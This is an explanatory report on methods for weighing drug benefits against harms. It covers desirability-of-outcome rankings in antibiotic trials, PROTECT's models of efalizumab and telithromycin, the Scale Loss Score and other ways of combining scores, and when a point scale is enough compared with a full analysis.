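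*The DOOR is open* (Hamasaki, He and Evans, 2023) describes a free web tool for these calculations. Its standard edition needs only the number of patients in each category, so a patient or doctor could try out their own points in a few minutes. But an ordinary trial report gives the rate of each event separately, and readers can't work out the category counts from those rates, so the investigators have to publish the counts.

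### Who decides the order

For most diseases, death is the worst category, and the hard part is ranking the outcomes between death and full recovery. In an early ARLG survey, reported in *Good Studies Evaluate the Disease While Great Studies Evaluate the Patient* (2018), infectious disease clinicians ranked 20 cases of bloodstream infection with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* by how desirable each patient's overall result was. According to Hamasaki and colleagues, the clinicians treated clinical failure, infectious complications and serious adverse events as about equally important, and considered more events worse than fewer. The simple count in the DORI-05 categories comes from that finding.

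Reed and Gouda (2025), in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, note that most trials using ranking methods have relied on clinicians for the order, although studies show that patients and physicians differ about which events matter most. They describe a survey in which 1,028 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, judged nine clinical events. Patients of different ages, sexes and races put the events in much the same order, but the weights varied by sex and race. That is a good argument for ranking, since people may agree on the order of events even when they disagree about how much worse one is than another. It is also a reason to let the points vary from one patient to another.

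Finer, Pulia and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Desirability of Outcome Ranking for Adults with Non-severe Community-acquired Pneumonia*, note that there is no standard method for building a desirability of outcome ranking (DOOR) scale and little evidence on whether patients and clinicians rank outcomes alike. They wrote nine short case descriptions, ranging from full recovery to readmission and death, and asked patients and clinicians to rank them. The fuller report, *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, combines the two groups' rankings and merges neighbouring cases whose rankings did not differ significantly. A drawback of this rule is that a smaller survey finds fewer significant differences and so produces fewer categories, even if people's views are the same.

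Points for partial credit can come from similar surveys of clinicians or from questionnaires in which patients describe their own health.

### Standard categories for drug approval

If every research team defines its own categories, a company could choose ones that make its drug look better. ARLG therefore set up a task force in the spring of 2020 to design DOOR outcomes for the trials that companies submit for approval of new antibiotics, according to Healio's *DOOR analysis strategy can be successfully applied to infectious disease RCTs* (2023). ARLG has worked with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the four types of infection for which antibiotics are most often approved: abdominal infections, urinary infections, pneumonia acquired in hospital or on a ventilator, and skin infections. Regulators wanted to know whether the categories could prioritize efficacy or safety, and Hamasaki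 and colleagues report that such versions were easy to construct.

For abdominal infections, Kinamon and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, tested a draft ranking on patient records from nine trials with 5,022 participants. The draft had no separate component for further operations or procedures, though about 17% of patients had needed one, more than had a serious adverse event (9.9%) or an infectious complication (14.6%). They added that component and counted up to two events of each of these three kinds, plus clinical failure, so ranks ran from 0 for no events to 8 for death.

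Kinamon and colleagues' rules count some events twice. An infectious complication that is also a serious adverse event adds two to a patient's rank, and an additive score has to avoid such overlap. The researchers also acknowledge that, because they worked from old records, they left out patients' own views and had to assume which events patients care about.

None of the nine trials showed a significant difference, with DOOR probabilities from 47.4% to 50.3% for the new drug. However, seven of the nine were below 50%, and an average weighted by each trial's precision is about 48.6% (interval 47.3% to 49.9%), which slightly favours the comparison drugs. Kinamon and colleagues did not pool the trials, because their designs and definitions differed, so this average is only a rough guide. It suggests that using a standard scale across trials could reveal small differences that no single trial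 can detect.

ARLG now offers a form for urinary infection trials, *DOOR Data Collection Tool for Complicated Urinary Tract Infection (cUTI) Trials* (2026), which investigators fill in alongside the trial's usual paperwork, starting with whether the participant has died. Ajumobi, Waack and colleagues built categories for a dangerous fungal infection from two trials in the FDA's files in *Exploration of a Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR) Endpoint for Invasive Aspergillosis* (2026). CIOMS, which published the principle of threes in 1998, recommends in its 2025 report that investigators specify a DOOR outcome in the trial protocol, in parallel with the usual measures of efficacy and safety. Kinamon and colleagues proposed, more modestly, that their own scale start as a secondary outcome in future trials.

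### Deaths against milder events

A ranking ignores how much worse one outcome is than another, so a large drop in mild events can hide a small rise in serious ones. Suppose that out of 100 patients on standard care, 60 survive without events, 35 survive with an event and 5 die. Out of 100 on a new drug, the numbers are 70, 23 and 7. The new drug's DOOR probability is 54.4%, although it causes two more deaths per hundred patients. With 500 patients in each group, that probability would be significantly above 50%, but the rise in deaths would not be statistically significant.

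Hamasaki and colleagues reply that partial credit is designed to address this concern, and that a complete DOOR analysis also reports every component separately. In the example, the new drug spares ten patients an event but leads to two more deaths, so it comes out ahead only if surviving with an event is worth less than 83 points. A reader who thinks an event is much milder than that will find no advantage. The reply is sound only if trial reports give partial credit as much space as the DOOR probability and use scoring keys that reflect values someone would hold.

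Something similar happened in EMPULSE, a trial of empagliflozin for acute heart failure that used a related method. Investigators compared pairs of patients on death, then on heart failure events, then on a symptom questionnaire, moving down the list only when a pair tied. Few patients died (6.2%) or had a heart failure event (12.6%), so most pairs reached the questionnaire. Reed and Gouda report that about two-thirds of the wins came from the questionnaire, even though the average difference in symptom scores was 4.45 points, just short of the 5 to 10 that doctors usually consider important.

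DOOR normally leaves tied pairs tied, but analysts can add a tiebreaker. Howard-Anderson, Hamasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Application of a Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR) Endpoint*, used a quality-of-life questionnaire to separate tied patients in a skin infection trial of omadacycline and linezolid. The DOOR probability was 52.1% without the tiebreaker and did not change significantly with it. In *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone*, a reanalysis of a trial in resistant bloodstream infections, the probability that adding a second antibiotic gave a worse result was 54.5%, and it rose only to 55.6% when length of hospital stay broke the ties. Both tiebreakers did little harm, but a tiebreaker on a minor outcome has the same weakness as the questionnaire in EMPULSE.

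### Timing

A single category at the end of a trial also does not show when events happened. De Backer, Verbeeck and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Hamasaki, illustrate this in *Navigating the Landscape of Hierarchical Multi-Component Strategies* with simulated data on 200 intensive-care patients followed for 28 days. They built seven categories from death, being home on day 28 and days off a ventilator. They ranked a patient who needed a ventilator for only a day or two but was still in hospital above one who spent most of the month on a ventilator but got home, and they acknowledge that their ordering is arbitrary.

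The choice of method also changed whether the result was statistically significant. On the same simulated patients, the DOOR analysis gave a p-value of 0.052, and pairwise comparisons in strict order of importance gave 0.015. De Backer and colleagues say they didn't design the example as a fair contest between the methods, but an investigator who could choose the analysis after seeing the data could report the significant result.

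Their alternative is to classify each patient every day as at home, in hospital, on a ventilator or dead. People easily agree on how to rank these states for a single day, and a statistical model can then estimate how many days patients on each treatment spend unwell. Hamasaki and colleagues are working on a similar extension, which they call "sliding DOOR", to compare the time patients spend in the best and worst categories. Both approaches need daily records, and someone still has to decide how many days on a ventilator are as bad as dying.

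### Two antibiotics or one

Ceftazidime-avibactam is a standard drug for infections with a highly resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, but intensive-care doctors still disagree about whether to add a second antibiotic. Marino, Maraolo and colleagues (2026), in *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment*, applied DOOR to this question using the records of 123 patients in five Italian intensive-care units. Of these patients, 77 had received the drug alone and 46 a combination. The researchers used three categories: alive at 30 days without a relapse, alive with a relapse, and dead.

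The DOOR probability was 54.7% in favour of the combination, with an interval of 48.9% to 60.4%. Marino and colleagues then tried three grading keys, one that put survival first, one that put avoiding events first, and one in between. None produced a significant difference.

The direction of the DOOR result in this study depends far more on the adjustment for differences between patients than on the categories or the points. In the raw records, 33% of patients on the combination died and 17% relapsed, compared with 20% and 4% on the single drug. But doctors had given the combination to sicker patients. After the researchers reweighted the records to make the groups comparable, estimated 30-day survival was 74% with the combination and 61% with the single drug. No weighting could make the groups match fully, because nine patients on the combination had pneumonia without a bloodstream infection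 and nobody on the single drug did.

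## Efalizumab and telithromycin: two drugs that test the full analysis

Partial credit lets a reader change the points but not the categories, which the trial's designers have already chosen. In a full analysis, the people deciding about a drug choose the attributes, ranges, curves and weights themselves. PROTECT, the European drug safety consortium, tried this on several medicines that were or had been on the market. Its results for efalizumab and telithromycin both favoured the drug, even though regulators had restricted or removed it.

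### The efalizumab model

Efalizumab (Raptiva) is an antibody for psoriasis, a chronic immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. European regulators approved it in September 2004 for adults with moderate to severe disease who could not use other whole-body treatments or had not responded to them. The company's safety report listed three cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and usually fatal viral disease of the brain, by late 2008. In February 2009 the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee recommended suspending the drug. The company declined to run trials that could have led regulators to lift the suspension, and the European Commission withdrew the authorisation in June.

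On 1 December 2011 a small group met at the agency to model the decision as regulators had faced it in early 2009. Phillips and Zafiropoulos (2013) facilitated the meeting and describe it in *Supplement 2 to Wave 1 Case Study Report 1:b:iii*. The listed participants included two people from Merck Serono, the company responsible for the drug in Europe, one from Pfizer, one from the Danish Medicines Agency and two from Imperial College London. Two PROTECT members had already collected the data.

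The group began with an effects tree, a diagram that sorts the attributes into favourable and unfavourable effects, then into smaller clusters. It chose five favourable effects, all from 12-week trials, and ten unfavourable ones, half from the trials and half from reports after approval. It left out the many side effects it thought could not change the balance. For each attribute, it set a range wide enough to cover the data and their uncertainty. Software then converted each result to a value from 0 to 100. This report rounds the values for nine of the fifteen attributes.

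| Attribute | Range, worst to best | Efalizumab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis score at least 75% better | 0% to 60% of patients | 29.5%, value 49 | 2.7%, value 5 |
| Psoriasis score at least 50% better | 0% to 60% of patients | 54.9%, value 92 | 16.7%, value 28 |
| Doctor rates skin clear or almost clear | 0% to 40% of patients | 29.5%, value 74 | 5.1%, value 13 |
| Lesions minimal or gone | 0% to 40% of patients | 32.1%, value 80 | 2.9%, value 7 |
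| Gain in skin-related quality of life | 0 to 10 points | 5.8, value 58 | 2.1, value 21 |
| Serious infections per 100 patient-years | 3 to 0 | 2.83, value 6 | 1.4, value 53 |
| Haemolytic anaemia (destruction of red blood cells) | 25 cases to 0 | 24, value 4 | 0, value 100 |
| Aseptic meningitis | 30 cases to 0 | 29, value 3 | 0, value 100 |
| PML | 5 cases to 0 | 3, on a curve | 0, value 100 |

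Every value function was a straight line except the one for PML. On a straight line from zero to five cases, three cases would lose 60% of the value. The group thought the first few cases mattered more than that, so it drew a curve that falls steeply from zero cases and then flattens.

The next step was to assign swing weights, starting within each cluster. Among the doctors' ratings, the 75% improvement got 100, the clear-skin rating 80 and the 50% improvement 25. The swing in quality of life got 80 on the same scale. Among the harms, PML got 100 and serious infections 20.

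The group then had to compare a favourable effect with an unfavourable one to put all the weights on one scale. After considerable debate, it agreed that going from five cases of PML to none was worth half as much as raising the share of patients with a 75% improvement from 0% to 60%, though not everyone accepted this. The software then scaled the weights to add up to 100, which gave the favourable effects about 78 and the unfavourable ones 22. The 75% improvement alone had about 25, and PML had about 13.

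Efalizumab scored 51 and placebo 31. The drug gained 39.3 points over placebo on the favourable effects and lost 19.5 on the unfavourable ones, a net lead of 19.8.

### What the sensitivity tests found

The group tested the disputed comparison by making the two swings equal instead of two to one. The scores became 43 for efalizumab and 42 for placebo. They are this close because the PML comparison is the only link between the two sides of the tree, so doubling the weight of PML doubles the weight of every unfavourable effect. The loss rises from 19.5 to 39, which almost cancels the gain of 39.3.

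Changing one attribute's weight at a time had much less effect. No change to the weight of a single favourable effect could put placebo ahead. Of the harms, PML came closest to doing so, but its weight of about 13 would have had to rise by more than 15 points. Phillips and Zafiropoulos therefore called the model robust.

Testing one weight at a time cannot detect overlap between attributes, and here the overlap is large. Four of the five favourable effects are doctors' ratings of the same skin in the same week, and together they hold about 58 of the 100 points of weight. The group noticed that patients with a 75% improvement also count among those with a 50% improvement, and it allowed for this in the weights of those two attributes. But if the 75% improvement had been the only doctors' rating, at its existing weight, the favourable effects would have added about 19 points, roughly the same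 as the 19.5 lost to harms. The drug's advantage therefore depends on whether the four ratings together deserved 58 points. Under Edwards's rule for overlapping attributes, the group would have considered that question directly.

The table gives the harms reported after approval as counts of cases, without the number of patients treated. Five cases of PML are a much worse result among 5,000 patients than among 50,000, so the two-to-one judgement has no fixed meaning without that number. The range also stops at five cases, so a sixth case would not have lowered the drug's score.

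### The model against the 2009 decision

The committee explained in 2009 that the benefits were modest and that there was a risk of serious side effects, including PML. Phillips and Zafiropoulos argue that "modest" described the share of patients who responded, which was under a third, and that a patient who did respond could improve a great deal. They concede that their model may be incomplete. The public documents do not show which data the regulators relied on or how they combined them, and nobody could recover those judgements two years later.

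The comparison with placebo is probably a larger reason for the difference. When Europe approved efalizumab, it was the only antibody available for the disease. According to Micaleff, Callreus and colleagues (2013), in *Benefit*, regulators approved etanercept, infliximab and adalimumab for similar patients in the following months, and doctors had more safety experience with those drugs because they also treated other diseases. Pink Sheet's *Raptiva Withdrawal Shows Comparative Safety Focus From New, Decisive FDA* (2009) similarly interprets the American withdrawal as a sign that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would act firmly when comparable treatments existed. In the 2011 model, a drug that caused no PML but otherwise matched efalizumab would have scored up to 13 points higher. The group had usable data only for efalizumab and placebo. It also could not model a two-year limit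 on treatment, which regulators and the company had discussed.

The designer of a ready-made scale would have settled most of these questions before anyone looked at the drug, by choosing which harms count, how wide each range is, how steeply the first few deaths lower the score, and how many cleared patients offset one case of PML. The principle of threes gives PML 3 points for being fatal, 3 for being permanent and 1 for being rare. The total of 7 would be the same for three cases or thirty, as long as the disease stayed rare. TURBO would have counted only two of the ten harms. The conference participants could see that the answer depended mainly on the exchange rate between psoriasis and PML, and could change that rate to see what happened, but they still had to accept the attributes and data they had started with.

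### Five field tests with national regulators

The European Medicines Agency had already tried the method with five national agencies. Between October 2010 and February 2011, facilitators visited the medicines agencies of France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain, and each agency picked a drug it was assessing at the time. Four to six people attended each meeting, always including clinical assessors and experts in the disease. They started at about nine in the morning and had a working model by the end of the afternoon. They later received a report of about 30 pages.

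Choosing and defining the attributes was one of the harder parts. The assessment reports listed far more effects than could matter, and the groups dropped those that failed minimum requirements, such as effects that had no data, were clinically unimportant or duplicated another effect. Definitions were scattered across documents or missing, and the facilitators sometimes had to look them up on the web. The five finished trees had little in common. Infections appeared in four, and no attribute appeared in all five.

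Participants could also test bad scenarios. Of the five drugs, one for a rare disease had the largest lead over placebo, but its evidence came from a single study with very few patients. The group replaced the average benefits with the lower ends of their confidence intervals and the infection rate with the upper end of its interval. The lead fell to 5 points, and a small increase in the weight on infections then put placebo ahead.

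At the start of the day, 19 participants answered 20 questions about their agency's usual process on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end of the day, they answered the same questions about the modelling session. Answers were more favourable for the session on all 20 questions, by an average of 1.12 points. The largest gains were for testing different perspectives easily (2.95 points) and for exploring how more or less uncertainty affects the balance (2.47).

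These figures show that assessors liked the method, which matters because regulators will not use a method they dislike, but they don't show that it led to better decisions. The people who ran the workshop also handed out the questionnaires, there was no comparison group, and each agency chose a drug it thought suited to modelling. The agency acknowledged the last point and said it was too early to tell which drugs need a model.

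One day was also enough because everyone present already knew the drug and most had helped to write about it. For lack of time, the facilitators did not record the reasons for each judgement, which would have added an hour or two. They expected the effort to halve once people knew the routine. Adoption was still slow. Phillips (2015), in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Benefit-Risk Decision-Making*, told a PROTECT symposium that no regulator anywhere was using quantitative modelling to handle the data on a new drug.

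### Telithromycin and the self-limiting illness

Telithromycin (Ketek) is an antibiotic that Europe approved in July 2001 for pneumonia caught outside hospital, flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, sinusitis and throat infections. Reports of liver failure, visual disturbances, loss of consciousness and worsening of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis led regulators to review it in 2006.

In December that year the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 3 to keep the pneumonia use and 17 to 2 against each of the uses for bronchitis and sinusitis. According to Pink Sheet (2006), a key reason was that the latter two illnesses usually clear up without treatment. The company had shown only that telithromycin was non-inferior to other antibiotics, and the advisers did not accept that as enough proof of benefit there. The FDA removed both uses in February 2007. Quartey, Hallgreen and colleagues (2012), in *Benefit*,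 tested several benefit-risk methods on the question of whether that removal was justified.

The additive model gave telithromycin more support for sinusitis, a use the FDA removed, than for pneumonia, a use the FDA kept. It compared the drug with a pool of rival antibiotics on cure rate, weighted at 30%, and four side effects, with weights of 25% for fainting and 15% each for liver, heart and eye problems. Saint-Hilary, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *A novel measure of drug benefit–risk assessment based on Scale Loss Score*, report a 71% probability that telithromycin is better than its rivals for sinusitis and a 59% probability for pneumonia.

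On the average results for sinusitis, telithromycin leads the rival drugs by 0.049 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its higher cure rate (82.8% against 77.2%) adds 0.112 to its lead, while liver problems subtract 0.048 and eye problems 0.057. Heart problems add 0.009. Fainting, one of the harms that had worried regulators, adds 0.034 because 0.1% of telithromycin patients fainted against 0.2% on the rival drugs, and the range for fainting was only 0% to 1%. About two-thirds of the lead therefore comes from a difference in fainting of roughly one patient in a thousand.

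The two infections had the same weights but very different ranges. The cure rate ran from 40% to 100% for pneumonia and from 71% to 86% for sinusitis, so the same 30% weight makes one percentage point of cure count four times as much for sinusitis, the milder illness. PROTECT's *Sarac's Benefit-Risk Assessment Method (SBRAM)* uses a simpler scheme with the same weakness. It weights each criterion 1, 2 or 3, and gives cure a 3 for all four infections.

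The advisers argued that a cure is worth less when the illness would probably have gone away without treatment. In the additive model, that is a reason to lower the weight on cure. If the other weights stay in proportion, the rival antibiotics score higher than telithromycin in sinusitis once the weight on cure falls below about 0.19.

### The Scale Loss Score

Saint-Hilary and colleagues concluded instead that the problem was adding the benefit and harm terms together. They illustrated this with two pairs of invented drugs, giving harm three times the weight of benefit, so that each drug's score is 0.25 times the probability of benefit plus 0.75 times the probability of avoiding harm.

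| | Patients helped | Patients harmed | Additive score | Loss score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0% | 9% | 0.6825 | infinite |
| Drug B | 30% | 20% | 0.6750 | 2.53 |
| Drug C | 96% | 100% | 0.2400 | infinite |
| Drug D | 50% | 85% | 0.2375 | 5.34 |

The additive score ranks A, which helps nobody, above B, and C, which harms everyone, above D. Finer curves or more precise data would not change these rankings, because the example has no bands and every number is exact.

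The Scale Loss Score in the last column is their replacement. Lower is better, and for any number of attributes the formula is:

loss = (1/v1)^w1 + (1/v2)^w2 + ... + (1/vn)^wn

Each v is again a value from 0 to 1 and each w is a weight. For drug B, the loss is (1/0.30)^0.25 + (1/0.80)^0.75 = 1.35 + 1.18 = 2.53. As any value approaches 0, its term grows without limit, so a drug with no benefit or with the worst possible harm can never be preferred to one that avoids both extremes. Weights elicited for an additive model need a small adjustment before they are used in this formula. For example, an additive weight of 0.25 becomes 0.30, so that the additive score and the loss imply the same trade-off when benefit and harm are both at the middle of their ranges.

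The formula also allows a larger increase in harm for the same gain in benefit when benefit is low. Suppose benefit and harm have equal weights and a drug harms 20% of patients. If a new version raises the share helped from 15% to 30%, it can harm up to about 72% of patients before its loss score is worse than the original's. If it raises the share helped from 80% to 95%, the limit is about 32%. With the additive score, the limit is 35% in both cases.

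For sinusitis, the loss score cut the probability that telithromycin was better from 71% to 55%, mainly because the drug's rate of eye problems (1.3%) was close to the model's worst case of 2%. For pneumonia, the probability fell from 59% to 51%. Saint-Hilary and colleagues consider these results closer to the regulators' view. But telithromycin is still slightly more likely to be better for sinusitis, at 55%, or 62% with unadjusted weights. In the researchers' simulations, they recommended a drug only when the probability passed 80%, and the original 71% was also below that threshold.

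The loss score also omits the advisers' reason. Like the additive model, it compares telithromycin with other antibiotics, and it has no term for patients who recover on their own.

### Four ways of combining the same values

Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2022), in *A comparison of various aggregation functions in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compared the additive and loss scores with two others. If b is the value of the benefit and s the value of safety, and both matter equally, the four scores are:

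| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear (additive) | 0.5b + 0.5s |
| Multi-linear | 0.4b + 0.4s + 0.2bs |
| Product | √b × √s |
| Scale Loss Score (lower is better) | 1/√b + 1/√s |

The product model gives a score of 0 whenever either value is 0. The multi-linear model adds a term that raises the score of drugs that do well on both, and Menzies and colleagues fixed the size of that term at 0.2.

They simulated trials of two drugs with 100 patients on each. They combined nine profiles for drug 1 with 81 for drug 2, covering benefit and harm rates from 10% to 90%, and ran 2,500 trials of each of the 729 combinations. A model recommended drug 1 if, given the trial's data, the probability that it was the better drug was above 80%. The last four columns show the share of trials in which each model recommended drug 1.

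| Drug 1: helped, harmed | Drug 2: helped, harmed | Linear | Multi-linear | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 20%, 10% | 2% | 8% | 70% | 90% |
| 50%, 50% | 70%, 70% | 20% | 25% | 49% | 61% |
| 50%, 50% | 90%, 70% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 30% |
| 10%, 10% | 60%, 70% | 68% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 90%, 90% | 80%, 90% | 75% | 68% | 27% | 23% |

All four models agreed when one drug was clearly better on both counts, except in cases like the last row. In that row, drug 1 helps more patients without harming more, but the product and loss scores penalise a 90% harm rate so heavily that the extra benefit barely changes them. The loss score recommended the inferior drug in 17% of trials. Menzies and colleagues reply that nobody should recommend either drug. Their reply is less convincing for a fatal disease whose only treatments are highly toxic.

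The linear model was also more sensitive than the other models to whether the same patients had both the benefit and the harm. A strong positive correlation changed the chance of recommending drug 1 by at least five percentage points in 101 of the 729 combinations for the linear model, 91 for the multi-linear, 44 for the product and 25 for the loss score. (The paper's row of totals swaps the multi-linear and product figures.) The loss score changed least partly because of its penalties. When drug 1 helps only 10% of patients, the loss score hardly ever recommends it, with or without correlation.

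Menzies and colleagues also reanalysed a depression trial with four equally weighted attributes: response to treatment, nausea, insomnia and anxiety. The probability that the antidepressant fluoxetine was better than placebo was 7% with the linear model, 9% with the multi-linear model, 37% with the product model and 47% with the loss score. Placebo patients often improve, and 37% of them responded in this trial. But because the response scale started at 20%, that response rate had a value of only 0.28.

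Menzies and colleagues recommend the product or loss score, depending on how severely the decision-maker wants to penalise extremes. Their simulations accurately describe how the four models behave, but can't show which one matches people's preferences, because nobody asked any patients or regulators. They judged the models by two properties that Saint-Hilary and colleagues had proposed, and two of the three authors had worked on that earlier paper. In the third row of the table, drug 2 helps 40 more patients per hundred and harms 20 more, with benefit and harm equally important. Many people would choose drug 2, which the linear model recommended in 92% of trials and the loss score in 13%.

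### The case for adding

The two invented pairs are much less persuasive when no treatment is one of the options. A patient who takes nothing gets no benefit or harm from a drug, and so scores 0.75 on the additive scale, higher than drug A (0.6825), drug B (0.6750) and both of the others. As long as no treatment is on the list, a useless drug with any side effects can't come first. The loss score gives no treatment an infinite loss, and so ranks a drug that helps 1% of patients and harms 90% above it. Saint-Hilary and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise that the additive model may be more reliable when one option has no efficacy. For sinusitis, the FDA's advisers cared about the comparison with no treatment.

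The loss score's falling tolerance for harm is also hard to justify for event rates, since every patient cured counts equally. Economists usually justify curved preferences on the grounds that a person who already has a lot of something values more of it less. That reasoning applies better to one person's months of life than to the number of people cured.

An additive model can include a curve where one is justified, as the efalizumab model did for PML. The European Medicines Agency illustrated its field tests with an imaginary arthritis drug, using a curve for cancers among patients. No cancers scores 100, a rate of 0.5% scores 50, 1% scores 20 and 2% scores 0. Saint-Hilary and colleagues accept that curves for the separate attributes could reproduce the falling tolerance for risk, but warn that project teams may find them hard to draw.

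The penalty scores also depend on where each range begins. For the second patient in the invented cancer trial, who fears infections as much as an early death, standard care scores 0.51 and the drug 0.48 in the additive model. The product model with the same weights reverses the order, with 0.42 for standard care and 0.47 for the drug. Standard care's median survival of 12 months is near the bottom of the 10-to-20-month range, so it scores close to zero and lowers the product sharply. If the range instead starts at 0 months and the weight on survival doubles to match, standard care scores 0.66 and the drug 0.60 in the product model. Standard care scores higher in the additive model with either range. Multiplying is therefore safest where zero means a complete absence of the thing measured, as with length of life in the quality-adjusted life year. For the same reason, a point scale whose lowest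 band earns 0 points can't use the loss score as it stands, because one result in that band would make the loss infinite.

A decision-maker can deal with extremes before adding any scores by setting minimum requirements, such as a proven benefit over no treatment and a ceiling on fatal harms, and scoring only the drugs that pass. ESMO's minimum gain in median survival works in a similar way. Many extreme drugs are already excluded during development, because companies usually stop testing useless or very toxic drugs before they apply for approval. Saint-Hilary and colleagues make the same point, and see the loss score as most useful early in development, when such drugs are still being tested. The drawback of a minimum requirement is that it adds a new cut-point, and a trial can land on the wrong side of it by chance.

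## When a point scale is enough and when a full analysis is needed

A point scale is enough if a full analysis would lead to the same choice, or if a wrong answer would do little damage. A few simple calculations are usually enough to check this. PROTECT's full analysis of efalizumab required two people to collect data, a day-long meeting and special software, whereas one reader can grade a published cancer trial on ESMO's form.

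### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it bands | Who set the points | How uncertainty enters | How harms count | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of threes | Seriousness, duration, incidence | CIOMS working group | It doesn't | Same points as benefits, no weights | First look at a marketed drug with a new side effect |
| TURBO | Severity and frequency | Willem Amery, at Janssen | It doesn't | Worst harm up to 5 points, second up to 2 | Overview of one drug or several rivals |
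| Eli Lilly's model | Every attribute | The people judging the drug | It doesn't | Those people weight them | Discussion among companies, regulators and doctors |
| ASCO's score | Side effects | ASCO's task force | A survival result must be significant to count | By grade and frequency, up to 20 points either way | A doctor and patient choosing a treatment |
| ESMO's scale | Hazard ratios and months gained | ESMO's working group | End of the interval that favours the drug | Can raise or lower the grade | Health policy and guidelines |
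| German grades | Relative effect on each outcome | IQWiG | End of the interval least favourable to the drug, plus a level of certainty | Stricter cut-points for milder harms, then a written judgement | Added benefit, before price negotiations |
| DOOR with partial credit | Whole patient outcomes | Investigators, or any reader | Interval around the difference in averages | Through the points for each category | Comparing the groups in one trial |
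| Full analysis | Nothing | The people deciding | Sensitivity tests or simulation | Swing weights | One difficult decision |

A ready-made scale comes with a policy on weak evidence, which is lenient in ESMO's scale and strict in Germany's. It also comes with fixed weights, except in partial credit and the Lilly model, where users can supply their own.

### Conditions for relying on points

A scale saves work only if the same kind of decision keeps coming up. Each workshop in EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project work package 3 report* occupied four to six assessors for a day, and the facilitators then had to write it up. Suppose a full analysis takes ten working days in all and designing a sound scale takes a hundred. Ignoring the few minutes each scoring takes, the scale saves work from the eleventh decision on.

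A point scale also needs the decisions to be alike, because a weight fits only one range of results and one kind of illness, as telithromycin's two infections showed. An agency judging its first drug for a rare disease, or a harm no earlier drug has caused, needs a full analysis because nobody has yet thought about the weights.

The study must also report every outcome that matters. The invented cancer drug led standard care by 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. Adding an unrecorded outcome such as fatigue would erase that lead if patients gave it 15% of the weight and the drug was worse on it by half the range. When important results lie outside the trial, someone has to collect them and put them in a common unit. IMI PROTECT's *Analysis* lists this among the strengths of MCDA, which can combine percentages, case counts and rates as long as people can say how much each result matters to them.

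A point scale is enough only if the options' total scores are also far apart. With five equal bands for every attribute, banding alone can change the gap between two options by up to 0.2, and chance in the study can change it further. The invented drug leads by 0.09, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.4. The standard error of that lead is roughly 0.15, nearly all of it from survival. Banding changed the lead by only 0.04.

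A full analysis of those 240 patients would show how uncertain the trial's result is, but only further data would reduce that uncertainty. Replacing bands with curves is most useful when the study is large and the options are close, because rounding is then the main source of error.

A point scale is enough only if other reasonable points also give the same answer, which a reader can test by doubling the points for harms and, separately, halving them. Doubling them on the 20-point scale turns the invented drug's 11 to 10 lead into a 16 to 14 win for standard care. In the continuous model, the order changes when the weight on survival falls below 0.49, if the weights on the two harms keep their ratio. Lung cancer patients gave survival a weight of about 0.6 in a choice survey and 0.32 in swing weighting, so reasonable weights fall on both sides of 0.49. The choice here depends on the patient's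 own weights, so someone has to ask for them.

If the drug had raised median survival to 19 months, with severe infections in 5% of patients and nerve damage in 20%, it would have scored 17 points against 10. Doubling the harm points would make the scores 22 to 16, and halving them would make them 14.5 to 7. Even at 14.4 months, the low end of the interval for a trial with 200 deaths, the drug would lead by 13 to 10. A full analysis would be very unlikely to change which option scores higher.

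Finally, what happens after scoring matters. The World Health Organization uses ESMO grades to screen cancer drugs for evaluation. Such a screen should be lenient, and somebody should look at the drugs just below the cutoff, because a good drug that is screened out may never be evaluated, while passing a weak one wastes an evaluation.

Ratta, Skanji and colleagues (2026), in *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection*, use an additive score in a similar way. Their trial design starts with several doses of one drug. At an interim check, they combine the efficacy and safety results, using weights fixed in advance, and estimate the probability that each dose has a better total than the control. The trial continues with the best dose and ends with an ordinary test of whether that dose works. In simulations, the design was particularly good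 at stopping harmful doses early.

In this design, a generous score cannot get a useless drug through the final test, but the score alone decides which doses the trial drops. Ratta and colleagues also note that adding points assumes good efficacy can make up for poor safety, and they suggest the Scale Loss Score where it can't. Points alone are not enough when no later step can correct a mistake, such as when a regulator refuses a drug or an insurer stops paying for one.

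### What the guidance recommends

IMI PROTECT advises starting with a table of results. If one drug is better on every attribute, weights are unnecessary. If one of two drugs lowers cholesterol in ten more patients per hundred and causes passing nausea in three more, most people can weigh those effects in their heads. According to IMI PROTECT, weighing without numbers is adequate when there are few attributes, few drugs, and an intuitively clear difference in importance between the attributes. If any of these conditions fails, the comparison becomes too hard to do mentally and a quantitative model can help.

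The example of a case too hard for unaided judgement gives the percentage of patients who have each outcome on three imaginary obesity drugs.

| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cholesterol | 45 | 42 | 51 |
| Weight loss | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Passing nausea | 17 | 14 | 21 |
| Gastric ulcer | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In the example, drug 1 is the best choice under almost any sensible weights. It is better than drug 3 on everything except cholesterol. Per hundred patients, it lowers cholesterol in 6 fewer but causes 4 fewer ulcers, so it is better overall if avoiding one ulcer matters at least as much as lowering cholesterol in 1.5 patients. Compared with drug 2, it causes 2 fewer ulcers and lowers cholesterol in 3 more patients, but 2 fewer patients lose weight and 3 more have nausea. It is better overall if avoiding an ulcer matters at least 2.5 times as much as one patient losing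 weight or avoiding nausea. Most people would accept both conditions.

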